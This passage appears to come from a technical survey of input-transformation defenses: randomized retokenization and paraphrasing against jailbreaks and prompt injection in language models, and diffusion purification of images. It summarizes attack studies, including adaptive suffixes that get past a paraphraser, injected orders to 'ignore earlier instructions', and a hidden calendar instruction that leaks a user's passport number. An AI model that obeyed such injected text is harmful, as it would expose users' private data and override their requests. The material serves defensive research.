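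The last column shows a harm that the defense itself caused. Vicuna had learned to refuse plain harmful requests with their canonical split, but BPE-dropout split them in less familiar ways, and compliance rose from 6% to 11%. The defense had moved these inputs out of the distribution the model was hardened on. Jain and colleagues concluded much the same, that the models had learned to refuse properly tokenized requests but not broken ones. Two years later, Geh and colleagues used a search to exploit that weakness deliberately.

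Retokenization also made answers to ordinary prompts worse. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. Breaking up tokens makes the prompt longer, so less text fits within the model's token limit.

Jain and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, a suffix of single characters separated by spaces, which dropout can't break up further. With dropout on, this suffix did no better than the original one on Vicuna or Guanaco. This is weak evidence for the defense, because they optimized the suffix with dropout off. An attacker who knew about the dropout would look for a suffix that works across many random splits.

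### Refusal and confusion

Retokenization can lower the attack success rate by garbling a harmful request, without the model recognizing the harm and refusing. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), a study of 59 small models, retokenization reduced average attack success to nearly 0.2 for most attacks. But one model, MobiLlama, read "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant answer. Losing the request's meaning this way counts as a success for the defense when the request is harmful, but it produces a wrong answer when a customer asks how to report identity theft.

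Confused replies can also make retokenization look worse than it is. *SafeDecoding* (2024), which proposes a different defense, counted an attack as successful whenever the reply contained no standard refusal phrase. By that measure, retokenization raised Vicuna's compliance with plain AdvBench requests from 8% to 30%, and with a second set of harmful requests from 17% to 33%. GPT-4 also rated how harmful the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages rose much less, from 1.34 to 1.58 on AdvBench and from 1.58 to 1.74 on the second set. Retokenization did make Vicuna refuse less often, but many of the extra replies were probably too muddled to be useful to an attacker.

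In the same tests, random splitting worked much better against gibberish suffixes than against DeepInception, a jailbreak that wraps the request in a fictional story. On Vicuna, it reduced the suffixes' success rate from 100% to 42% and their average harm rating from 4.7 to 1.58. DeepInception's success rate stayed at 100%, and its harm rating fell only from 3.62 to 3.16. A story doesn't depend on exact tokens, so breaking them up leaves most of the attack in place.

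Random splitting adds little computing time. In the *SafeDecoding* tests, it increased Vicuna's time per token by 4%, compared with 80% for paraphrasing the prompt. It may also harm ordinary work less than paraphrasing does. In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), GPT-4's average score on its assigned tasks fell by 0.06 with retokenization and by 0.14 with paraphrasing.

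The effect of BPE-dropout also varies with the language of the prompt. According to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), the canonical split that Qwen3 uses for Bengali, Tamil, Armenian and six other languages is already close to one token per character. BPE-dropout can hardly split such text further. A developer who measured the defense only on English attacks would overestimate its effect in those languages.

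### Training on random splits

To restore the lost refusals, Jain and colleagues suggested also applying BPE-dropout during fine-tuning, so that the model learns to refuse a request however the tokenizer splits it. This would train the system on the outputs of its map. Some developers already randomize splits for other reasons. For example, Zheng and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3's developers randomly broke up some tokens made of several punctuation marks, to help the model with prompts that end partway through a token.

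In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (April 2026), Steger, Li and colleagues tested such training by fine-tuning a small Llama model on questions about spelling, such as which of four words contains the most b's. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 94.0% of the questions correctly with canonical splits, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 percentage points with random ones. They then fine-tuned it on random splits using Uniform-K, which fixes how far a split is from the canonical one and picks among all splits at that distance with equal probability. At a medium setting, the model scored 96.2% on canonical splits and 0.6 points lower on random ones.

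They also attacked the models with a version of Geh and colleagues' search, this time looking for the split most likely to produce a wrong answer. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1%, while the model trained with Uniform-K scored 69.6%, about 25 points below its own accuracy on canonical splits. Random splits had barely lowered the Uniform-K model's accuracy, so testing on them alone would have missed nearly all of its remaining weakness.

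Steger and colleagues found that models trained on a wider set of splits resisted the stronger searches better. An earlier method, StochasTok, misses some splits because it works by repeatedly dividing a token into two smaller tokens. It can't divide "revolution" into re + vol + ution, for example, if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Making the probabilities more even within the same set of splits brought no significant improvement. For a defender, making every split possible in training therefore matters more than making them equally likely. BPE-dropout can produce a wide variety of splits but favors some so heavily that others may hardly ever appear in training. It still made the models more robust than ordinary fine-tuning did, though the more uniform methods matched or beat it.

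Developers can also introduce random splits at stages other than fine-tuning. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) found that BPE-dropout usually helped most when used in both pre-training and fine-tuning, and that using it only in fine-tuning could do harm when data was scarce. But when Steger and colleagues pre-trained a very small model on random splits, it became worse at predicting normally split text, with perplexity rising from about 30 to 53. They also put five solved examples in the prompt of a larger Llama model without changing its weights. When the examples were split at random, accuracy under attack rose from 18.8% to about 50%.

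These experiments all measured accuracy, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Steger and colleagues did not test whether their models refuse harmful requests. Their results make Jain and colleagues' remedy more plausible, but a model could learn to count letters under any split and still refuse harmful requests only under the canonical one. Testing this would require fine-tuning a model on randomly split harmful requests paired with refusals, then running Geh and colleagues' original search against it.

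## Paraphrasing prompts before the model reads them

A paraphraser rewrites the attacker's text, whereas random splitting changes only how that text is divided into tokens. The paraphrase is ordinary prose, tokenized in the standard way, so it should resemble the plain requests that developers trained the model to refuse.

### From the original prompt to the paraphrase

Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, as their paraphraser. They prompted it with "paraphrase the following sentences:" followed by the user's full input, and passed its output to the protected model. One prompt was a request for a script to hijack a self-driving car and make it crash, followed by an optimized suffix. ChatGPT dropped the suffix and reworded the request as one for a program that takes control of an autonomous vehicle and makes it collide, which the protected model refused.

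They let ChatGPT vary its choice of words, so an attacker could not know exactly which paraphrase would reach the model. They limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens.

Rewriting destroys exact sequences of tokens. In this experiment, an optimizer had adjusted each 20-token suffix over 500 steps until those particular tokens made Vicuna and Guanaco comply. A paraphraser tends to drop or garble such a string, and a garbled copy is unlikely to work. The paraphraser keeps the apparent point of the text, including the request and often any story or justification that the attacker has wrapped around it.

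The wording of the instruction can determine whether paraphrasing works at all. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes an attempt to reuse a standard paraphrasing instruction with GPT-4o. The model kept replying with a sentence about the cutoff date of its training data, apparently because it was paraphrasing something other than the text it was given. It produced proper paraphrases only after the experimenters wrote a new system prompt and sent the text separately, as the user's message.

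### The results of 2023

The table gives the share of harmful requests with which each model complied in the tests by Jain and colleagues.

| Model | Request with suffix | Request with suffix, paraphrased | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Guanaco | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Alpaca | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. No attack that had failed on Vicuna without the paraphraser succeeded with it. By the error bound, these figures imply that η is at least 0 for Vicuna and 0.02 for Guanaco, compared with 0.46 for random splitting on Vicuna. They are only lower limits, and the attack tested the map weakly because the optimizer had produced the suffixes without a paraphraser in place.

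Alpaca still complied with 88% of the paraphrased requests, because it had almost no trained refusal for paraphrasing to restore. The small improvement from 95% for plain requests came from ChatGPT, which sometimes recognized a request as harmful and did not paraphrase it, so Alpaca never received it. An attacker therefore has to get past the safety training of both models. This extra barrier helps most when the paraphraser has more safety training than the model it protects.

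### The cost to ordinary prompts

Paraphrasing also made the models' answers to harmless prompts worse. On AlpacaEval, performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues traced part of the loss to ChatGPT occasionally answering a prompt instead of paraphrasing it. The protected model then received the answer as if it were the user's request, and Vicuna responded by thanking the user for the information. The researchers expected larger losses on prompts that contain solved examples for the model to imitate.

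How much a paraphrase loses depends on the task. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* tested GPT-4 on seven tasks after paraphrasing the text it had to work on. Accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.77 at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and fell only from 0.96 to 0.93 at judging sentiment. But the score for correcting grammar fell from 0.48 to 0.01, because a paraphraser rewrites the faulty sentence before the model can correct it. Accuracy at detecting hate speech fell from 0.79 to 0.50, possibly because the paraphrases were politer than the originals. In both of these tasks, the exact wording is part of the meaning m that the map has to preserve.

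### Summarizing, translating and working back from the answer

A defense can also transform prompts in ways other than paraphrasing. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a defense that makes several copies of a prompt, transforms each one and sends them to the model separately. The transformations include correcting spelling, changing verb tense and summarizing. One example in the paper is an attack that asks for help with mail fraud in a fictional world where crime is legal. Correcting the spelling leaves this prompt unchanged because it has no misspellings, but a summary may omit the fictional world and keep the request.

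Summaries also leave out details that honest users need. To limit this loss, the system includes a small network that picks a transformation for each prompt, so harmless prompts can get a light one, such as a change of tense. But the strength of the defense then depends on which transformation the network picks, and an attacker can try to make a prompt look as if it needs only a light one.

The survey *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025) lists translation as another of the transformations. If developers did most of a model's safety training in English, translating a request from a less common language into English would vary the wording and also move the request closer to the distribution they hardened the model on. The translator would have to understand that language at least as well as the model does.

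In the back-translation defense from *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024), the protected model first responds to the original prompt. A language model then infers what request would have produced that response, and the protected model receives the inferred request. If it refuses, the system also refuses the original prompt. In one example, the attack cast GPT-3.5 as a criminal mastermind planning a heist, and GPT-3.5 began to write the plan. The inferred request was to steal from a high-value target, without the role-play.

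In back-translation, the model that infers the request never reads the attacker's prompt, so the attacker can influence it only through the words of the first response. The method can also avoid the loss of quality for ordinary users, because the system uses the inferred request only to decide whether to release an answer to the original prompt. It is therefore partly a detector, but it relies on the model's existing refusals and needs no examples of attacks. It requires at least two extra model calls, and it can't help when the model would also comply with the plain request.

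### Rewriting what an agent reads

To defend against prompt injection, a system can paraphrase the web page, email or file that an agent retrieves. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* scored attacks from 0 to 1 by how well GPT-4 performed the attacker's task. With no defense, the average score was between 0.73 and 0.76 for every user task. With paraphrasing, it ranged from 0.06 when the user's task was identifying duplicate sentences to 0.46 when it was correcting grammar. The attacks combined a fake answer to the user's task, an order to ignore earlier instructions, and a new task. Paraphrasing can disrupt this combination, but it doesn't reliably remove the new task.

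Newer designs give the rewriter the user's request. The tool-output "firewall" in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a language model the user's task along with the retrieved text, and instructs it to remove any injected instruction unrelated to that task. *CausalArmor* (2026) goes further and instructs its rewriter to keep only the facts relevant to the user's request. If the user wants to know when a meeting starts, the rewriter can drop an order to forward private emails without losing anything the user needs. This is harder when the user asks the agent to carry out the steps in a document, because the rewriter then has to preserve the instructions the user wants followed.

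The firewall's developers reported near-zero attack success on three standard benchmarks with most of the agent's usefulness intact, according to *No More, No Less* (2026), which uses the firewall as a baseline. But a rewriter must recognize injected instructions before it can delete them, so its performance on a benchmark's attacks is a poor guide to how it will handle unfamiliar ones.

A rewriter that only changes the tone did much worse in a recent test. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted attacks in the files and program output read by agents that run commands on a computer. Their rewriter turned the text into neutral, factual statements but left code, file paths and numbers unchanged. Averaged over five models, attack success fell from 58.2% to 41.9%, but it rose by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 for Qwen2.5-14B.

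An agent can't repair a program whose code has been paraphrased, so the exemption for code was necessary, but it also let through any commands the attacker had supplied. Neutral wording may even have helped some attacks. In tests without a defense, Nguyen and colleagues observed that GPT-5 often carried out injected instructions because it mistook them for legitimate steps in the user's task, and an order restated as a fact could look even more like such a step. In the same comparison, repeatedly telling the agent to follow only the user's task reduced attack success to 14.3%. The researchers chose tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable and did not run every model on all of them, so the differences between defenses are more informative than the exact rates. The five models were also small or inexpensive, not the strongest available in 2026.

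Paraphrasing can't help unless it changes the text that the attacker controls. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), an attacker plants a document designed to appear among the top five results when a system searches for material relevant to a user's question. Paraphrasing the question typically reduced the planted document's chance of appearing by less than 10%, presumably because the new question still meant the same thing. When the attacker designed the document with several paraphrases of the question in mind, the attack worked at least as well as before.

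### Google's tests on Gemini

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed public tests of paraphrasing on a commercial model. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 summarize a calendar invitation in which an attacker had hidden instructions. An attack succeeded if Gemini copied the user's passport number into the shared event, where the attacker could read it. As a defense, a second model paraphrased the invitation before Gemini read it.

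They used three automated attacks. Beam Search adds strings of random-looking tokens. Actor Critic and TAP both use a language model to write and improve attacks in ordinary language. TAP needs only Gemini's replies, while Actor Critic also uses the probabilities of Gemini's possible outputs. For each method, they measured how often its best attack succeeded on 500 test conversations, first with attacks developed against Gemini alone and then with attacks developed against Gemini and the paraphraser together.

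| Attack | No defense | Paraphrasing, ordinary attack | Paraphrasing, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| TAP | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% |

Paraphrasing worked best against attacks that used random-looking tokens and worst against those written in fluent prose, as expected, since it changes wording but keeps meaning. When TAP could refine its prompts against the paraphraser, it succeeded nearly as often as it had without the defense.

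The other two attacks did worse when tuned against the defense. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended system gave these methods a noisy signal to optimize, so they missed stronger attacks. Stronger attacks did exist, since the ordinary versions succeeded more often against the same defense. An attacker can try both versions, so the higher figure in each row is the fairer measure of security.

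Paraphrasing had looked much stronger in earlier tests. On two versions of Gemini 1.5, it cut the success rates of Beam Search and Actor Critic from between 84% and 99% to 1% or less, and TAP's to 40% and 36%. Those attacks were not adaptive, and they targeted an email tool instead of a calendar, so newer models may not be the only reason for the difference. Shi and colleagues concluded that developers need to test defenses again on every new model.

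Paraphrasing did no measurable harm to Gemini's summaries. On 10,000 summaries of emails without attacks, an automatic quality rating rose from 0.287 to 0.305, a small change compared with the spread of the scores. But summarizing depends little on the exact wording of the input. Shi and colleagues warn that paraphrasing could harm complicated or detailed prompts, and that their data might not show it. They also point out that a paraphraser with stricter safety training than the main model could refuse to rewrite some texts.

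Paraphrasing also delays every response, because the main model cannot start until the paraphraser finishes. A classifier that looks for attacks can run while the main model writes its answer, since the system can discard the answer if the classifier detects an attack. A smaller paraphraser would be faster but more likely to lose details.

Defenses that need less compute did better in the same tests. A warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal private information kept the success rates of all three adaptive attacks below 11%. The warning needs no second model, but it interferes when a user wants to share private information with someone they trust.

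### When the paraphraser passes the attack on

An attacker can write part of the prompt to make the paraphraser copy an adversarial string into its output. Jain and colleagues did this with access to the paraphraser's weights, and expected it to be harder without that access.

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested this defense in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They chose a simple rule, that the model must never write the word "purple", because anyone can check whether a reply contains a given word, whereas experimenters often disagree about whether a reply is harmful. They trained three models to avoid the word and used ChatGPT to paraphrase each prompt before the models read it. The defense succeeded at least 99.6% of the time, both on ordinary questions that invited the word and on questions with optimized suffixes.

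When they then wrote prompts with the paraphraser in mind, the defense succeeded only 10.2% of the time for a Llama model, 17.9% for Llama-2-chat and 37.5% for Vicuna. They had the weights of the protected models but not of ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, and they didn't need an optimizer to get a suffix past it.

With the paraphraser in place, the models made no errors on ordinary questions, so the H(B) term of the error bound was close to zero. An attack still succeeded 89.8% of the time against the Llama model, so η must be at least about 0.90 for such prompts. Because the trained model was reliable on ordinary paraphrases, nearly all of the failure came from the map's lack of coverage.

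The same weakness affects agents. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested a paraphraser that rewrote the outside content read by two small agents. Strings optimized against the agent but not the paraphraser succeeded in 53% of cases with an agent based on Vicuna and 8% with one based on Llama 3. Strings optimized against both the agent and the paraphraser succeeded in 79% and 54%. Without any defense or optimized string, the injected instructions had worked in 56% and 9% of cases, so the adaptive attacker did better against the defended agents than a simple attacker did against undefended ones. The adaptive attacker had white-box access to every component, including the paraphraser, which was the same model as the agent.

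One response is to make the rewriter less capable of obeying what it reads. *CommandSans* (2025) replaces free rewriting with a model that labels which tokens in the retrieved text belong to instructions aimed at an AI system, and deletes those tokens. *CommandSans* argues that the model must be able to identify instructions but not follow them, or the defense would itself be open to prompt injection. An attacker can still try to make the model mislabel an instruction, but can't order it to write new text.

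*SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules instead of a model. The rules remove forged markers of conversation turns, passages that address the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's account number has changed. Attackers can't manipulate the rules into copying an attack. But the rules describe known kinds of attack, and one rule matches the template that a benchmark wraps around its injections, so defenders must again anticipate what attackers will write.

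### When the attack is in the meaning

Even a paraphraser that nobody has manipulated will preserve a persuasive story, because the story is part of the prompt's meaning. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested semantic smoothing against attacks that use such stories, in 1,200 conversations with several models. With the defense, the average attack success rate was 16.0%, 2.7 percentage points higher than without it. The success rate rose from 24% to 32% for Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% for Granite, but stayed at or near zero for models that already resisted the attacks.

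This defense sends several paraphrases of a prompt to the model and takes a vote on the results. Voting makes the system give its usual answer to a request more consistently, which can make things worse if that answer is harmful. Suppose that each paraphrase independently gets a harmful answer with probability p, and that the system follows the majority of seven. If p is 10%, the majority is harmful only about 0.3% of the time. If p is 60%, it is harmful about 71% of the time.

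In the experiment's votes, the copies of a given prompt tended to be either all safe or all jailbroken, so the result depended on the prompt's meaning and hardly at all on its wording. *Breaking the Assumptions* suggests that the rates rose because a paraphrase occasionally expressed the request in a way the model had not learned to refuse. Other attackers deliberately use this effect by rewriting harmful requests to be more persuasive.

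For attacks that wrap a request in a story, a designer could ask the paraphraser for a shorter, blunter restatement that drops the story and keeps the request, as back-translation and summarizing can do. But context sometimes makes a request legitimate. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose and explains that a patient has just taken it needs a different answer from someone who asks only the bare question. The paraphraser would have to judge whether the context is sincere, and it has no better information for this than the protected model does.

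### How much an attack costs

In 2023, Jain and colleagues thought that defenses like paraphrasing might work better for language models than similar defenses had for images. An attack on an image classifier can succeed after a single gradient calculation, while the suffix attacks they studied needed thousands of model evaluations and five to six orders of magnitude more computation than image attacks. They argued that existing text optimizers were too weak to satisfy several goals at once, such as fooling a model and evading a filter. They left open whether better optimizers would change this.

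Later evaluators were less hopeful. Kim and colleagues concluded that attackers can always exploit the gap between a rule about inputs and the outputs a defender wants to prevent. Zhan and colleagues attacked with an optimizer from the same family as the one Jain and colleagues had used, and with white-box access it did manage both to get through the paraphraser and to take control of the agent.

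Google's tests give no sign that paraphrasing increases the number of queries an attacker needs. TAP needed 4,320 queries to find its best attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0, and 1,080 to find one that worked 95.2% of the time through the paraphraser (Shi and colleagues). Such searches vary from run to run, so the lower count doesn't show that paraphrasing reduces the number of queries needed.

Much of the disagreement arises because each side considered a different kind of attack. The 2023 argument was about optimizers that search for strings of tokens, and it has held up fairly well for attackers without the weights. Beam Search, one such optimizer, reached only 4.8% when it ran its search against Google's paraphraser. But attackers can now use a language model to write and revise attacks in ordinary prose, which paraphrasers are designed to preserve.

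## Purifying images with diffusion models

Purifying an image is roughly like paraphrasing a prompt. A generative model redraws each picture to resemble ordinary data, and a classifier labels the result. The classifier can be a standard one because its developers trained it on ordinary photographs. Most attacks on photographs are faint patterns spread over the whole picture, which the redrawing is meant to remove.

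### From filters to generative models

The earliest input transformations for images were simple filters, such as blurring, JPEG compression and rounding colors to fewer levels. They remove fine detail, which often includes the attacker's pattern. But they also remove real texture, and an attacker who knows the filter can look for a pattern that survives it.

A generative model learns which details are typical of real pictures, so it can in principle be more selective. Two defenses published in 2018 used this idea. Defense-GAN used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short list of numbers into a picture. The defense searched for the list whose picture best matched the input and gave that picture to the classifier. PixelDefend used a model that predicts each pixel from those before it, and adjusted the input's pixels toward more probable values.

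These early purifiers did poorly against adaptive attackers. Nie and colleagues list PixelDefend at 95% accuracy on unaltered pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, but at 9% under an adaptive attack. They also tested newer generative models on face portraits, using a classifier that detects eyeglasses. A GAN that searched for a matching face had a robust accuracy of 10.8%, while one with a second network that computed the GAN's input numbers directly from the picture reached 75.0%. In terms of the error bound, a variational autoencoder, which compresses a picture and rebuilds it, had excellent preservation and no coverage. Its accuracy was 99.4% on unaltered portraits and 0% on attacked ones, probably because it rebuilt the attack along with the face.

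Nie and colleagues blame such failures on the generative models of the time. GANs often reproduce only part of the variety in their training data, and some other models produce poor images or add too little randomness. Diffusion models had improved on both variety and quality by 2021, so the team used them to build its purifier, DiffPure.

### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) describes one process that turns pictures into noise and another that does the reverse.

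The forward process adds Gaussian noise to a picture in 1,000 small steps. Gaussian noise consists of random numbers from a bell curve, drawn separately for each pixel value. Each step also scales the picture's pixel values down slightly, so that almost nothing but noise remains after the last step. This process involves no learning.

For the reverse process, the developers train a neural network to estimate noise. They pick a training picture, a step number and a noise pattern at random, mix the picture and the noise in the proportions for that step, and give the mixture to the network. They adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the noise they added. The network can only estimate the noise well by learning what pictures look like, since the mixture alone doesn't show which part is noise.

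To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise. At each step, it subtracts a small part of the network's noise estimate, scales the picture up slightly and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. After 1,000 steps, it has a new picture that resembles the training data without copying any one example.

*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) replaced the separate steps with a continuous time t, which runs from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise. Reversing the process exactly requires knowing the score at each time. The score is the direction in which a small change to the noisy picture would raise its probability fastest. The network's noise estimate gives this direction, because removing noise makes a picture more probable.

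### The DiffPure procedure

DiffPure starts the reverse process partway, from a noisy version of the picture that arrives. It has three steps.

1. It mixes the input x with fresh Gaussian noise ε, up to a chosen time t*:

   x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε.

The number α(t*) falls from 1 at t* = 0 to almost 0 at t* = 1. The first square root scales down the original picture, and the second sets the strength of the noise.

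2. It runs the learned reverse process from t* back to 0. Nie and colleagues used time steps of 0.001, so a t* of 0.1 takes 100 steps.

3. It gives the resulting picture to the classifier.

The first two steps are the map T, and the classifier is the system F. Nie and colleagues used diffusion models that other researchers had already trained without any attacked pictures. The map draws its noise after the input arrives, so an attacker can't predict the noise, as the error bound requires.

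### Two theorems about the amount of noise

Nie and colleagues justify the noising step with a theorem about the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical. Let p_t be the distribution of clean pictures after noising to time t, and q_t the distribution of attacked pictures after the same noising. Under mild smoothness conditions,

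d/dt KL(p_t ‖ q_t) = −½ β(t) · J(p_t, q_t) ≤ 0.

Here β(t) is the rate at which the process adds noise, and J is the average squared difference between the scores of the two distributions. Neither can be negative, so the divergence never grows, and it keeps shrinking until the distributions match. More generally, putting two distributions through the same random process can't make them easier to distinguish. This also applies to the reverse process.

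A small enough divergence would give a guarantee. If the KL divergence is D, the total variation distance is at most √(D/2), so a D of 0.0008 would make η at most 0.02. But the error bound would apply only if D were that small for each attacked picture, compared with clean pictures of the same object.

More noise brings the distributions closer together but also destroys the picture. The second theorem limits the distance between the clean picture x and the purified picture x̂:

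‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · S.

The double bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The attacker's alteration is a, and γ is half the integral of β(t) from time 0 to t*. C depends on the number of pixel values and the required probability that the bound holds, while S comes from an assumed limit on the length of the score. The last two terms grow with t* because γ does.

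The first theorem therefore favors a large t* and the second a small one. Neither gives a value, so Nie and colleagues chose t* by experiment. They used 0.1 for the most common attack on CIFAR-10, 0.15 for ImageNet (a collection of larger photographs), and 0.4 or 0.5 for the face portraits. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell steadily as t* rose. Robust accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at a t* between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack.

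A defender must therefore know something about the attack to choose the best t*, although training the diffusion model doesn't require this knowledge. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, point out that developers generally can't validate settings like t* properly, because diffusion models are trained without adversarial examples.

### How much of the attack survives the noise

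Nie and colleagues interpret the first theorem as showing that the added noise washes out the attack. The theorem shows that the divergence falls, but not how far it has fallen by t*. The size of the drop is easy to calculate for a single CIFAR-10 image and its attacked copy.

Nie and colleagues took their CIFAR-10 diffusion model from Song and colleagues, whose β(t) rises in a straight line from 0.1 at t = 0 to 20 at t = 1. Up to t* = 0.1, the total is

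0.1 × 0.1 + ½ × 19.9 × 0.1² = 0.1095,

so α(0.1) = e^(−0.1095) ≈ 0.896. The picture keeps √0.896 ≈ 0.95 of its scale, and the noise has a standard deviation of √0.104 ≈ 0.32 in each pixel value.

The usual attack on CIFAR-10 may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. Song and colleagues' model uses a scale from −1 to 1, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022), so the limit becomes 16/255, or about 0.063. Scaling the picture by 0.95 reduces even the largest allowed change to about 0.06. That is less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, so the noise hides the attack in any one pixel.

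But a CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values in all. The total length of the alteration is 0.059 × √3072 ≈ 3.3, which is about 10 standard deviations of the noise.

Someone who has both the clean picture and the attacked one can almost always tell which of them a noised copy came from. They subtract the clean picture, scaled by 0.95, from the copy and add up what is left, flipping the sign wherever the attacker lowered a value. The noise mostly cancels in this sum, but the attacker's 3,072 small changes, if present, all add up. The two possible averages of the sum lie about 10 standard deviations apart, so choosing the picture whose average is nearer gives the wrong answer only about once in six million cases.

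The KL divergence between the two noised copies is about 10.2²/2 = 52. Before noising it was infinite, because the distributions of two different fixed pictures don't overlap. Even after this reduction, the two copies are almost perfectly distinguishable, with a total variation distance of nearly 1.

Real attacks don't change every pixel value by the full amount. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025), the average alteration had a length of about 1.08, out of a possible 1.74, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That average is about 6 standard deviations of the noise, and at that length the same test would be wrong about once in 1,300 cases.

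Adding enough noise to hide the difference would ruin the picture. Reducing the full-strength alteration to one standard deviation of the noise would require a t* of about 0.5. That would scale the picture down to 28% and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.96, yet the test would still be right 69% of the time. This is harder with larger pictures, because the total length of an alteration to every pixel grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

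This is consistent with the theorem, which compares whole populations of pictures. Without the originals to subtract, noised attacked pictures may look much like noised clean ones as a group, even when the two versions of each picture are easy to tell apart. But similar populations don't guarantee correct labels. If a collection had equal numbers of cats and dogs, and an attacker could turn every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat, the population might hardly change while every label became wrong.

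Adding noise does not completely remove the difference between an altered image and the original, so DiffPure's security depends on the remaining difference having little effect on the denoiser and classifier. An attacker with white-box access can search for the alteration that most affects their combined output.

### What the denoiser does with the difference

The denoiser removes much of the difference between altered copies of a picture. Yuezhang and Wei fixed the random noise so that the same input always gave the same output, then purified many randomly altered copies of a picture. The copies' average distance from their center fell from 1.00 before purification to 0.24 afterwards, on the scale from 0 to 1. The noising step multiplies all differences by 0.95, so the denoiser did nearly all of the shrinking.

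According to their analysis, the denoiser shrinks changes that make a picture look less natural and largely preserves changes that lead from one natural-looking picture to another. A defender would want this, since faint speckle disappears and the shape of an animal remains. However, an average over random alterations can be misleading, because an attacker will choose an alteration that the denoiser shrinks less or that the classifier is more sensitive to.

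DiffPure doesn't usually recover the original picture. Yuezhang and Wei found that attacked pictures were at a distance of about 1.08 from the originals before purification and 3.64 afterwards. Purified pictures also looked less like the originals by a measure of visual similarity. The reverse process replaces detail destroyed by the noise with new detail, which varies somewhat with the noise used in each run. Purification can still help because the classifier needs to recognize the object, not the exact pixels.

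The second theorem is consistent with these measurements, but its bound is too loose to be reassuring. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, with the attack at full strength and a required probability of 95%, the bound's first two terms alone add up to about 31 on the scale from −1 to 1. Moving every pixel value by more than a quarter of its range could put a picture that far from the original, and could easily turn it into a picture of something else. The measured distance of 3.64 is only about 7 on this scale. The bound is also never smaller than the length of the attacker's alteration, so it can't show that purification brings a picture closer to the original.

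Two experiments suggest that the first theorem explains only part of DiffPure's robustness. Yuezhang and Wei measured the distance between the sets of attacked and clean images with FID, which compares sets of images using features extracted by a neural network. Purification reduced this distance, as expected from the theorem. But across versions of the method and values of t*, a smaller distance did not consistently come with higher robust accuracy.

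In the other experiment, Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one. The noising step was the same, so the theorem applied equally to both versions, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* that randomness is the main source of the measured robustness, because it keeps attackers from finding the most effective direction of attack. If they are right, a better search method could remove much of the protection.

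### The results reported in 2022

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with adversarial training using AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, which they applied to the purifier and classifier together. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.6%, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design. DiffPure was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 89.0% compared with 87.5%. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, its lead in robust accuracy ranged from 3 to almost 8 percentage points, depending on the classifier.

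The comparison on unseen attacks is more relevant to the purpose of a map. Nie and colleagues used three attacks on CIFAR-10. One limited the change to each pixel value, another limited the overall size of the change to the image, and the third, StAdv, shifted pixels slightly instead of changing their colors. The table gives each defense's accuracy in percent.

| Defense | No attack | Limit per pixel | Limit on total length | StAdv |
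|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the per-pixel attack | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Trained on the total-length attack | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
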